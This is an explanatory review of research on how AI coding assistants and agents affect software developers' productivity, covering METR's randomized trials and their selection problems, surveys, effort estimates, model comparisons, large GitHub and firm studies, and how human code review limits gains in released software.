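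Sixteen developers are a small sample, but the trial randomized their 246 tasks, which is enough to estimate an average effect for this group. The number of developers matters more for generalizing to others. When Becker and colleagues accounted for this by resampling developers and then their tasks, the confidence interval became somewhat wider. Because the published interval starts at only 2 percent, even a slightly wider one could include zero.

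An average can also hide large differences between people. By the trial's estimates, three quarters of the developers were slower with AI and some were faster, but each did so few tasks that the individual figures are very uncertain. The statistician Reinhart (2025), who uses the data for teaching in *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, suggests a hierarchical model, which can estimate a separate effect for each developer using data from all of them. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, fitted such a model to data from METR's follow-up trial. The average saving was 7 percent, and the largest estimate for any one developer was 25 percent. The follow-up trial involved later tools and mostly different developers, so its data cannot correct the 2025 result, but they are another reason not to apply an average to an individual.

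Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, a critique of the trial's statistics, objects to the design. METR's analysis treats each task as a separate unit, which assumes that working with AI on one task has no effect on the next. But the same person did both, and might start the second tired or with a better understanding of the code. The developers also chose the order of their tasks after the coin flip. Recht doubts that such data can give a precise estimate of the speed-up and would publish only the average and spread of the times in each group. This is a good reason not to take the 19 percent too literally, but it is not evidence that AI saved time. The plain averages show an even larger slowdown, and carryover between tasks could bias the result either way.

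Developers who had used Cursor before the trial were slowed down about as much as those who had not, and leaving out each person's first eight AI-allowed tasks made little difference. Many readers had suspected that the developers did not know how to use the tools. Only 44 percent had used Cursor before, though almost all had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, and METR gave everyone a short training session and occasional advice.

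More than 50 hours of practice with Cursor at first seemed to produce a speed-up of about 25 percent, but that figure came from a single developer. A second developer later told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. With that person included, the speed-up falls to roughly zero. The trial therefore gives little support to the idea that a few weeks of practice would have removed the slowdown, but it provides little evidence about expert AI users.

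One participant, the only active maintainer of a JavaScript project with a million lines of code, had hardly used coding agents before but doubted that inexperience was the main problem, because the training and some reading had seemed sufficient. The participant spent much of the time getting the agent to follow the project's conventions, which it ignored even though neighboring folders contained many examples. Writing permanent instructions for the agent might have been worthwhile over a longer period, the participant thought, but not for nine tasks on a few weekends.

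Because the developers were paid by the hour, they had no financial reason to hurry. This was true with and without AI, so it can explain the slowdown only if it affected the two kinds of work differently. It conceivably did, because a person in no hurry may let the wait for an AI turn into a longer break, which would fit the extra idle time in the recordings. METR had considered paying a bonus for each finished task but feared that developers would then split their tasks or lower their standards.

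A selection effect may also have biased the result, if the developers or tasks in the trial differed from those left out. Developers who depend heavily on AI had a reason to avoid a trial that would bar them from using it on half their tasks. One participant held back important or daunting tasks for fear that random assignment would rule out AI. If AI would have helped most with such work, the trial underestimated its value. Becker and colleagues heard of no such concerns while recruiting and left the question open. In METR's late-2025 follow-up, the same problem was severe enough to make the estimate unreliable.

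The objection that the projects were unusual is correct, but this limits how far the result applies and does not make the result wrong. Few programmers have spent five years on a single, very large project with strict reviewers. The tasks were also shorter than these developers' usual work and did not include reviewing other people's code or discussing designs.

### Why earlier trials found speed-ups

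In the Copilot trial, which ran in May and June 2022, Peng and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server. It only had to read a request as text and return the right reply, without handling real network traffic. The programmers started from a template and could see the 12 tests their code had to pass. They earned $160 if they finished within half an hour, and the amount fell in steps to $20 for those who took more than two and a half hours. Thirty-five programmers in each group finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without.

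Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) wanted a more realistic task for *How much does AI impact development speed*, so they asked 96 Google engineers to add a service that logs messages to ten existing files totaling 474 lines of code. The engineers worked with Google's own systems but did not know this code. Those with three AI features switched on took about 21 percent less time, though the confidence interval was wide.

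| Trial | Participants | Task | Finished when | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | A toy web server | 12 visible tests passed | −56% |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | A logging service in unfamiliar code | All tests passed | About −21% |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 open-source developers | 246 tasks from their own projects | Developer considered the work done, then made any changes from review | +19% |

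The two earlier results may be closer than they look. The confidence interval for Copilot's time saving runs from 21 to 89 percent, so its lower end matches the estimate from Google. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), every later study of a broader group of programmers has found a smaller effect than the Copilot result. The largest field experiment, by Cui and colleagues, found an effect roughly half as large and that less experienced developers gained most.

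The earlier trials used older tools than METR's. The 2022 version of Copilot could suggest code but could not search a project or run commands as Cursor's agent could. Better AI therefore cannot explain the earlier trials' better results, and the tasks are a more likely explanation. The models' training data probably included many simple web servers, and neither the freelancers nor the Google engineers had the years of experience with the code that would have let them work faster without help. METR's developers had that experience, and AI tools slowed them most on the kinds of tasks they knew best.

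The definition of finished work also matters, probably mostly because the prospect of review affected what developers did before they submitted their work. METR also counted the time spent on changes after review, but these took 15 minutes on average with AI and 9 without, a small and statistically insignificant difference for tasks of about two hours. Before submitting, three quarters of the developers read every line of AI-written code, and all of them said they submitted only high-quality work. A freelancer whose pay depends on speed has no reason to do this once the tests pass, and can accept code that METR's developers would have rewritten for the same reasons that maintainers reject patches with passing tests.

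Field experiments at companies avoid artificial tasks but often measure output less reliably. According to Paradis and colleagues, Cui and colleagues combined three such experiments, with 4,867 developers, and found that access to Copilot raised the number of pull requests by 26 percent. The number of pull requests can also rise if developers split the same work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this problem by fixing the tasks in advance, but this required developers who would let whether they could use AI be chosen at random.

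## Measuring speed-up when developers will not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and had much more trouble finding developers who would agree to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and warned that the results do not reliably show the current effect of AI tools.

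Fifty-seven developers took part, ten of them from the first trial. They had a median of ten years' experience and supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. The 47 new recruits worked on a wider range of projects, some of them small or recently started. METR kept the design of the first trial but paid $50 an hour instead of $150. By then, many open-source developers had started to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

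| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. The +19 and −18 percent figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier one covers all 16 developers and the later one covers only the ten who agreed to come back. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier. It bases this mainly on conversations with participants and considers its own data very weak evidence about the size of the increase.

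### How the largest savings dropped out of the data

Some developers refused to join the trial, and a growing share told METR that they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks they chose. One participant in the first trial was "torn" between helping the research and using tools they enjoyed. Because of the refusals, the trial lacks many of the developers who may gain most from AI. The lower pay probably made refusals more common, though METR's interviews and surveys suggest that higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

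The developers who did join chose which tasks to submit, and 30 to 50 percent of these developers said they held some back because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Each such task would have contributed a 90 percent time saving.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose developers have 100 equally long tasks. AI saves 10 percent of the time on half of them and 60 percent on the other half, so the true average saving is 35 percent. Now suppose the developers withhold 80 percent of the high-gain tasks. The trial then contains 50 low-gain tasks and only 10 high-gain ones:

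measured saving = (50 × 10% + 10 × 60%) ÷ 60 ≈ 18%

Random assignment gives a fair comparison for the 60 tasks in the trial, but their average speed-up is 18 percent, about half the 35 percent average for all 100 tasks. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would narrow the confidence interval around 18 percent without moving the estimate closer to 35.

The example is more extreme than METR's situation because it assumes that every developer withholds tasks. If 40 percent of developers withheld 80 percent of their high-gain tasks, the trial would lose 16 high-gain tasks and measure a saving of about 30 percent. METR notes that selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. However, developers absent from the trial add to the bias, and nobody has data on how much time AI saves them.

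Tasks were also lost after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. This can undo the benefit of randomization by making the two sets of completed tasks no longer comparable. If developers mostly abandon no-AI tasks that turn out to be long, the no-AI tasks they complete will be shorter on average, and AI will appear to save less time than it does. Adjusting for developers' forecasts, as in the first trial, helps only when they anticipated the difficulty.

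Agents also made working time hard to define. Suppose a developer could do a task by hand in an hour. An agent takes just as long, but the developer spends only 15 minutes giving instructions and checking the result, and works on something else in between. Counting only the 15 minutes gives a saving of 75 percent, while counting the full hour gives none. The shorter time is a better measure of the developer's effort, and the longer time is a better measure of how soon the work is ready. METR considers its time data unreliable for people who run several agents at once.

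METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true time saving. That seems right, since refusals and withheld tasks both hide large gains, but it is not certain. Some developers said that the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. If the work done with AI was worse, part of the measured saving was not a real gain.

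### Asking people what they gain

METR listed several possible replacements for its design, including shorter, more intensive trials at higher pay and trials that assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. The second option gives developers less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even fewer would agree to give up AI altogether, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect.

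A survey avoids the problem because nobody has to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders, how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR also asked about the value of the work in three differently worded questions, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much.

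Speed and value differ because people take on new tasks when AI makes them cheap. METR gives the example of an academic who builds a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the website takes up a tenth of the working week and AI does nothing for the rest, the academic's apparent speed is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times the speed without AI

Without AI, though, the academic would not have built the website, and the website may be worth very little. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), METR therefore separates the gain on the tasks people used to do, the gain on the tasks they do now, and the gain in value. Trials have the same problem, since participants may submit both old and new kinds of work.

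Several facts give reason to distrust the size of the survey's figures. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have unusual views on AI. Answers to two of the value questions should have roughly matched but did not. METR's staff, who knew that developers had overestimated their gains in 2025, reported the smallest increases in value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their increases.

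Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. In METR's first trial, which was under way that month, developers were slower with AI but believed they were faster. This is a reason not to treat 1.3 as a measurement, though it does not prove the survey wrong, because the two groups did different work. Similarly, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of studies on AI coding assistants, found that positive effects were more common in people's perceptions than in objective measures. It also counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study used about five.

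Surveys are still useful for tracking change over time if the wording stays the same. METR's respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. They answered the same question for all three dates in one survey, so the trend is based on what they remember and expect. METR wants to survey the same people again to compare their forecasts with what they later report. It also recommends asking managers, who may judge the value of their employees' work more soberly than the employees do.

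### Estimating effort from finished code

Researchers can also estimate how long completed work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI did this for the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Epoch AI gave three language models the details of each merged pull request and asked how many hours an experienced engineer would need to produce the same change by hand. It then took the middle estimate and divided the hours evenly among the days on which the developer had saved changes.

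The analysis focused on 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2025, they made changes that would have taken at least 24 hours without AI on 2 percent of their working days. The share fell to about 1 percent in the second half of that year, then rose to 5 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 percent in the second. The rise since late 2025 is the more reliable part of the trend, because the repository was new in early 2025 and the second-quarter 2025 figure rests on only 101 working days.

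This method uses real work, costs little and does not require a control group. But no engineer did the work without AI, so the comparison depends entirely on the models' estimates. For the typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. The estimates were much more consistent about which changes were larger, so the trend is more believable than the level. Even the trend could mislead, because a developer who thinks about a problem for three days and saves the code on the fourth appears to have done everything in one day.

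Epoch AI treats the results as an upper bound on the time saved because, without AI, the engineers would have built less or built it differently. METR's second trial probably gives a lower bound. The two bounds cannot be combined into a range for the true effect, because METR measured open-source developers on tasks they were willing to do by hand, while Epoch AI studied people who build a coding agent for a living.

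### Comparing one model with another

Developers who will not work without AI may still agree to use an older model. METR tried this in a pilot, which it published on November 30, 2026 as *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*. Participants all had the same task of speeding up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing AI model). METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active human time.

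Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached after eight hours. Dividing 8 by 4.4 gives METR's estimate of a 1.8-fold speed-up. Everyone had the same task, so nobody could withhold tasks on which AI helps most. The result was also a script's running time, which can be measured objectively without a reviewer.

However, the estimate comes from a single task with a clear numerical goal, the kind of work on which AI models already do well in benchmarks. METR counted active human time, so the speed-up in total elapsed time could differ. It published the pilot as a research note, a format it describes as unpolished and less thoroughly reviewed than its other research.

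The comparison also lacks a no-AI baseline. The speed-up from Fable 5 over no AI is 1.8 times the speed-up from Opus 4.6 on the same task, but the pilot doesn't show how large the Opus 4.6 speed-up is. If people with Opus 4.6 worked 1.5 times as fast as people without AI, those with Fable 5 would work 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them to 0.8 times their unaided speed, Fable 5 would bring them to only about 1.4 times.

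*we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes estimating how long fixed tasks would take without AI and then timing people who do them with the latest model. Timing people on fifty tasks that each take an hour with AI would cost about $10,000 per new model, and perhaps ten times as much for specialists in AI research or cybersecurity. This is cheap for a safety measurement, but estimates of unaided time can be very inaccurate, as the disagreement among Epoch AI's three models shows.

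A government order created a larger comparison between models by accident. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 became available, a US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who had used the model and compared them with 8,908 who used Claude Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Nobody could avoid the loss of the model by declining to take part, so willingness to work without it did not affect who was in the study. In simplified form, the calculation is

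effect = (Fable users' merge rate with the model − their rate without it) − (change in the other developers' rate over the same periods)

The merge rate is the share of pull requests merged within a week. Access to Fable 5 raised it by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3, although the model scored 11 points higher than Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Hua also examined five other model upgrades in 2026 and found no significant increase after any of them.

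These results are weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users already merged 93 percent of their pull requests within a week, so there was little room for improvement. In a sample that Hua checked, developers had merged 95 percent of the pull requests themselves, usually without anyone else's approval, so a merge seldom meant that an independent maintainer had accepted the work. The number of pull requests did not fall during the suspension either, but a one-line correction and a week's work can each count as one pull request. If developers gave Fable 5 harder tasks, they could achieve more without either measure changing.

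METR's pilot and Hua's study are therefore compatible, since the same model could greatly speed up one well-defined task without visibly changing merged pull requests. The pilot fixed the task and measured time, so it could capture a better model's full advantage. Hua's developers could change what they worked on, and nearly all their work already reached the measured outcome, a merged pull request.

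### Offering AI to people who have not adopted it

Researchers can still compare work with and without AI among people who do not yet depend on it. In March 2026, Anthropic recruited social scientists who had not adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of free access to Claude Code. *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (Anthropic, December 7, 2026) reports that after six months the 400 had started 14 percent more empirical projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

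Research projects in social science often take longer than six months, so the missing papers may just be delayed. Alternatively, AI may help most with starting a project. Following the same researchers for another year or two would help separate these explanations.

Like the trial of AI scribes in Los Angeles, this one measures the effect of having access to a tool rather than using it. The control group was free to use AI, and many did. In that group, 25 percent used AI to clean data, compared with 34 percent of those who received Claude Code. For analysis, the shares were 35 and 42 percent. Because use differed so little, even a tool that helped its users a great deal would produce only a modest difference between the groups.

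Researchers who had already chosen to adopt coding agents produced more than those who had not. But they may have been more productive anyway, and a trial of people who had not adopted agents cannot measure how much the adopters gain. Company experiments that randomly give developers access to AI have also been inconclusive. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of the introduction of two coding agents at Microsoft, reports that some of these experiments found no significant change in merged pull requests and others found a significant increase.

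| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Survey (METR) | How much people think they gain, across many kinds of work | Whether they are right |
| Effort estimates from merged code (Epoch AI) | Whether the amount of work in the code is growing | How long the engineers would have taken without AI, or what they would have built |
| Fixed task with two models (METR) | How much faster people are with the newer model on that task | The gain over no AI, or the gain on work people choose themselves |
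| Sudden loss of a model (Hua) | Whether the number and share of merged pull requests change | Whether developers took on harder or more valuable work |
| Free access for new users (Anthropic) | The effect of offering AI to people who have not adopted it | The gain for people who already rely on it |

### What adoption does to the measurement

As AI becomes more useful, developers withhold more high-gain tasks from a trial of AI against no AI, which makes the trial less accurate. If better models raise the saving on the high-gain half of the 100 tasks from 60 to 80 percent, and developers withhold 95 percent of those tasks instead of 80, the true average saving rises from 35 to 45 percent. But the measured saving falls from 18 to about 13 percent, because the trial contains so few high-gain tasks. Anyone who relied on the trial as a warning signal would conclude that AI had become less useful.

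METR expects this selection to grow stronger as models improve. Trials will also become more expensive, because participants lose more time on every task they have to do by hand. Studies that give new users free access will also become harder to run, because there will be fewer new users to recruit. Among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents doubled from 20 to 40 percent between March and October 2026.

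The refusals are a sign that developers value AI, and researchers could track how much money it takes to overcome them. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the answers varied enormously. It suggests a version in which some respondents actually lose access for a month. Even then, the amount would reflect people's beliefs about AI and their enjoyment of using it, as well as what they gain from it.

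Adoption can also bias a trial in AI's favor if people who rely on AI get worse at working without it. *cyborg evals*, another LessWrong post, describes a hypothetical task that took engineers eight hours in 2024 and now takes them 20 without AI. If they need six hours with AI, it saves 70 percent of their present unaided time but only 25 percent of their 2024 time. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) provides some indirect support for this concern. In this randomized trial with 52 developers, AI assistance lowered scores on a comprehension test, except among those who used it for explanations. The trial did not measure how fast developers later worked without AI.

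The same loss of practice would affect benchmarks that depend on human working times. If METR timed today's engineers on new tasks without AI, and they took longer than engineers would have in 2024, METR would overestimate both the length of the tasks and the models' time horizons. Times recorded before agents became common do not have this problem, but METR's older suite has few such times for very long tasks.

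## Why more code has not meant as much more software

After a pull request is merged, the project still has to publish the new code in a release, a numbered version that people can install, and people have to want it. Three large studies from 2026 found that developers with AI produced more code, but the two that also measured finished software found a much smaller increase there.

### From lines of code to releases

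*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines public records from GitHub, the main site for hosting software projects, with Microsoft's internal data on GitHub Copilot use. It covers more than 100,000 developers and three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. A sync agent, such as Claude Code, edits files and runs tests while the developer watches. An async agent works alone on an assigned task and submits a pull request.

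Nobody assigned these tools at random, so the economists matched each developer who adopted one with a similar developer who had been active on the same date a year earlier. They compared how much each developer's activity changed from its own earlier average. They used the previous year for the comparison group because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table gives their estimates for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial experimenting was over.

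| Measure | Autocomplete | Sync agents | Async agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not reported | +30% |

The gain shrinks at almost every stage. The main exception is that asynchronous agents increased pull requests more than commits, probably because the agents open pull requests themselves.

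Press reports and blogs give different release figures for this study. Quartz (2026) reports a 20 percent rise. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports a 30 percent rise in releases and a 180 percent rise in coding activity. muratbuffalo (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, attributes the 30 percent to async agents. In the paper, autocomplete raised releases by 10 percent and sync agents by 20 percent, and the 30 percent is the sum of the two. The paper gives no separate figure for async agents, which cannot publish releases themselves. Many of the developers measured for the sync-agent figure also used async agents, so that figure probably includes any releases async agents made possible.

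The 30 percent increase in releases combines Demirer and colleagues' estimates for different groups of developers. They never observed that increase in a single group that adopted all three kinds of tool. The autocomplete estimate comes from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the agent estimates from people who adopted agents in 2025. The 20 percent figure also averages very different results. Releases rose by 29 percent among Claude Code users and by about zero among users of GitHub's sync agent and of OpenAI Codex. The economists cannot tell how much of this difference comes from the tools and how much from the people who chose them.

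People may adopt a new tool just as they enter a busy period, which would make any tool look useful. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, a program for packaging software, was followed by a lasting 23 percent rise. Even if all of that 23 percent were bias, most of the 109 percent rise for sync agents would remain. The 20 percent rise in releases is less certain because it is much smaller, although Demirer and colleagues report that the two products without AI had much weaker effects at every stage.

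AI also tends to write longer code than people do, so the line counts probably exaggerate the gain in useful work, but that cannot explain the drop from commits to releases. The two rows also describe different people, which may explain some of the drop. A percentage change cannot be calculated from zero, so the release estimates leave out everyone who had published nothing in the weeks before adoption, which was most of the sample. Developers who publish releases are probably more active than average, and active developers gained less from AI. Sync agents raised commits by 62 percent in the most active quarter of developers and by 217 percent in the least active. However, the economists found the same pattern of shrinking gains at all levels of activity.

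### Apps that few people use

More software did reach the app stores. Apple's store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026. Google's Android store recovered modestly after years of decline, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

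Demirer and colleagues then added up the use of each month's new apps over their first three months, measured by ratings for Apple and downloads for Android and Chrome. The totals were flat or falling in all three stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 percent.

The shares don't quite support the economists' conclusion that the extra apps did not even help people find ones that suited them better. The share of Apple apps with at least ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 percent, but if the number of new apps grew by more than half over the same period, more apps than before had at least ten ratings. The flat totals are better evidence that the additional apps attracted few users. Those apps may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet. Ratings and downloads also exclude software that companies write for their own use.

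### Finished work inside companies

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from inside 718 firms. The data cover about 300 million work events between January 2021 and March 2026, including code changes, meetings and entries in Jira, a program teams use to track their tasks. Jellyfish, a company that sells analytics on engineering teams, supplied the data.

The firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared changes at firms that had adopted it with changes at firms that had not yet, or never did. This works if the firms would have changed in similar ways without AI. They argue that the timing depended largely on how long legal, security and purchasing checks took, which should have little to do with a firm's growth. The argument is plausible, but a well-run firm might finish its checks sooner and also improve faster for other reasons.

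After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30 percent, commits by 20 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. The number of Jira issues (single tasks) and epics (whole features or projects) that teams completed did not rise by a statistically significant amount. Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase of more than 12 percent, about half the increase in pull requests. Teams might have taken on larger tasks, which a count would miss, so Chen and Stratton also used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found that the average predicted time did not change.

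Code review seems to account for most of the missing gain. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and more of the submitted code needed revision. One would expect this if agents produce many changes that pass their tests but that maintainers would not merge as they stand.

A firm could also benefit by producing the same software with fewer engineers. Chen and Stratton found no clear change in employment, but they cannot rule out a fall of up to 13.8 percent in the number of engineers. Output per engineer could therefore have risen somewhat more than the number of completed issues did.

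### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest increase in a single company. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

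The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused all of this increase. He and colleagues estimated its effect by comparing the change in developers' output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a rise of 46 percent. About 12 percent came as soon as a developer adopted AI, and the rest built up as they used it more. The later gain is less certain because people who get more done also end up using more AI. Two stricter methods gave average adoption effects of only 14 and 18 percent, and neither met the usual threshold for statistical significance.

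When managers turn a count into a target, employees can raise it without doing more work. Even a large rise in a count can mean little. After Jellyfish turned on AI code review for its own engineers, the number of pull requests doubled, but their average size fell from 1,481 lines to 268, so two new pull requests contain far less code, on average, than one old one.

He and colleagues found no sign of this splitting. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers had no data on releases or completed issues, so they cannot tell what the additional code achieved.

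Human reviewers could not keep up. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The company filled the gap mainly with AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | About 39% | About 21% |

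The total number of pull requests grew so much that people still wrote comments on about two thirds more of them than before (0.21 × 3.1 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 1.7). That is close to what 1.5 times as many reviewers would do at their old pace. The number of pull requests without written human comments roughly quadrupled.

The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and developers were not unusually likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that quality stayed the same, because teams don't undo every faulty change and some defects take longer than a few weeks to appear. A constant share of a growing total also means more faulty changes overall, and each developer made about 1.4 times as many reversals as before.

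### Where the studies agree and differ

| | Demirer and colleagues | Chen and Stratton | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | More than 100,000 GitHub developers | 718 firms | 802 developers at one company |
| Pull requests | +65% with sync agents | +23% with agents | +46% (main estimate) |
| Finished software | Releases +20% with sync agents | No clear change, at most +12% | Not measured |
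| Code review | Not measured | Longer, with more comments and revisions | Longer for AI-written code, with more left to AI |

All three studies found that AI increased the number of pull requests. Their estimates differ partly because they cover different people. Chen and Stratton measured whole firms, including employees who rarely used the new tools. Demirer and colleagues followed individuals who had chosen to adopt a tool, and gave an occasional contributor as much weight as a full-time programmer. The company that He and colleagues studied had many new projects and no limit on spending on AI tools, and they regard its results as an upper bound for the industry.

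The age of the code matters too. Adopting AI raised pull requests by 44 percent in projects the company had started since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, an increase that was not statistically significant. This fits the idea that gains from AI are real on new code but shrink or reverse on mature code, which *Vibe Coding* proposes. That idea would also help explain why METR's developers, who worked on projects about ten years old, were slower with AI in early 2025.

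The studies differ on why the gains grow over time. Demirer and colleagues credit better models, because commits by early users of Claude Code rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. A study by He and colleagues found that gains grew as developers used AI more, but could not separate this from the effect of new models. Their test also found as large an effect in a month with no new model as after the real releases. Firms that adopt AI late should catch up quickly if better models are the main cause, but will need months if practice matters more.

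### How human work limits the gain

Economists often describe this kind of bottleneck with a production function, a formula that links output to the inputs behind it. A simplified version of the one that Demirer and colleagues use is

Y = [aX^ρ + (1 − a)H^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is finished software, X is AI-assisted coding, and H is the human work that follows, such as review, testing and preparing a release. The weight a sets how much output depends on coding. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is close to zero, the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, like frames and wheels for bicycles. When σ is above 1, a large supply of one can mostly replace the other.

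Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Suppose that X, H and Y all equal 1 before AI, and that a is 0.5 (an illustrative value). If AI raises coding by 180 percent and human work stays the same, then

Y = [0.5 × 2.8^(−3) + 0.5 × 1^(−3)]^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24

Output rises by only 24 percent. As X grows without limit, the first term falls to zero and Y approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26, so no increase in coding alone can raise output by more than about 26 percent. An AI model that writes code a thousand times faster would therefore add only about 2 percentage points to the gain from the 180 percent increase.

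The full model applies such a formula five times, once for each step from lines of code to releases. To estimate σ, Demirer and colleagues used only the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. In the best fit, the input from the previous stage has a weight of 0.75 at each step. With these values, a 228 percent rise in lines of code raises releases by about 9 percent, close to the 10 percent they measured. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9 percent. Sync agents raised releases by 20 percent, so if the model is right, they must already help with some later steps.

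These ceilings are much less certain than the formula makes them look. The economists fitted two numbers to five data points, assumed that every step works the same way, and call the result suggestive. The measured total of 30 percent is already above the 26 percent limit in the simplified example. muratbuffalo fits the same results with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed-up of the whole. In this fit, about 35 percent of the work benefits from AI, and the ceiling is a little over 53 percent. Amdahl's law is the same production function with σ = 0.5 and a = 0.35, so two reasonable readings of one study give ceilings that differ by a factor of two. In both, the gain levels off as long as the human work stays the same.

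### If AI takes over review

The same formula implies that output could rise quickly once the human work is no longer fixed. In the table, σ stays at 0.25 and a at 0.5, but AI also increases the capacity for downstream work.

| Rise in coding (X) | Rise in downstream capacity (H) | Rise in output (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 180% | None | 24% |
| Unlimited | None | 26% |
| 180% | 50% | 80% |
| 180% | 100% | 127% |
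| 180% | 180% | 180% |

Before AI, doubling downstream capacity would have raised output by 21 percent. After a 180 percent rise in coding, the same doubling raises output by 83 percent, from 1.24 to 2.27, because so much code is waiting for review. Releases could stay almost flat through several generations of better coding models, then jump when AI becomes able to review code. Slow growth in releases is therefore weak evidence that the models have stopped improving.

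The jump is this large only because the example combines all the downstream work in one step. In the five-step model, if the step where pull requests enter a project had unlimited capacity, autocomplete would increase releases by about 20 percent instead of about 9 percent. The other four steps would still need as much human work as before. A sudden jump would require AI to take over most of the downstream steps at about the same time.

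The company that doubled its pull requests is the best test so far of whether code review limits output, since AI reviewed most of its code by the end. Merged pull requests per engineer rose to 2.31 times their earlier level, so review did not stop the growth. But the rise was gradual. AI reviewers covered more pull requests than humans soon after the June 2025 announcement, yet output per developer did not double until the following April.

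Human review did not get faster either. In data from He and colleagues, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, 114 hours at its peak and 73 hours in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the same measure peaked at about 66 hours and then fell in early 2026, but only because more code skipped this kind of review. Atlassian reports that its AI reviewer shortened the time a pull request takes by 30.8 percent, but Atlassian makes the tool, and a shorter time does not show that the checking was as good.

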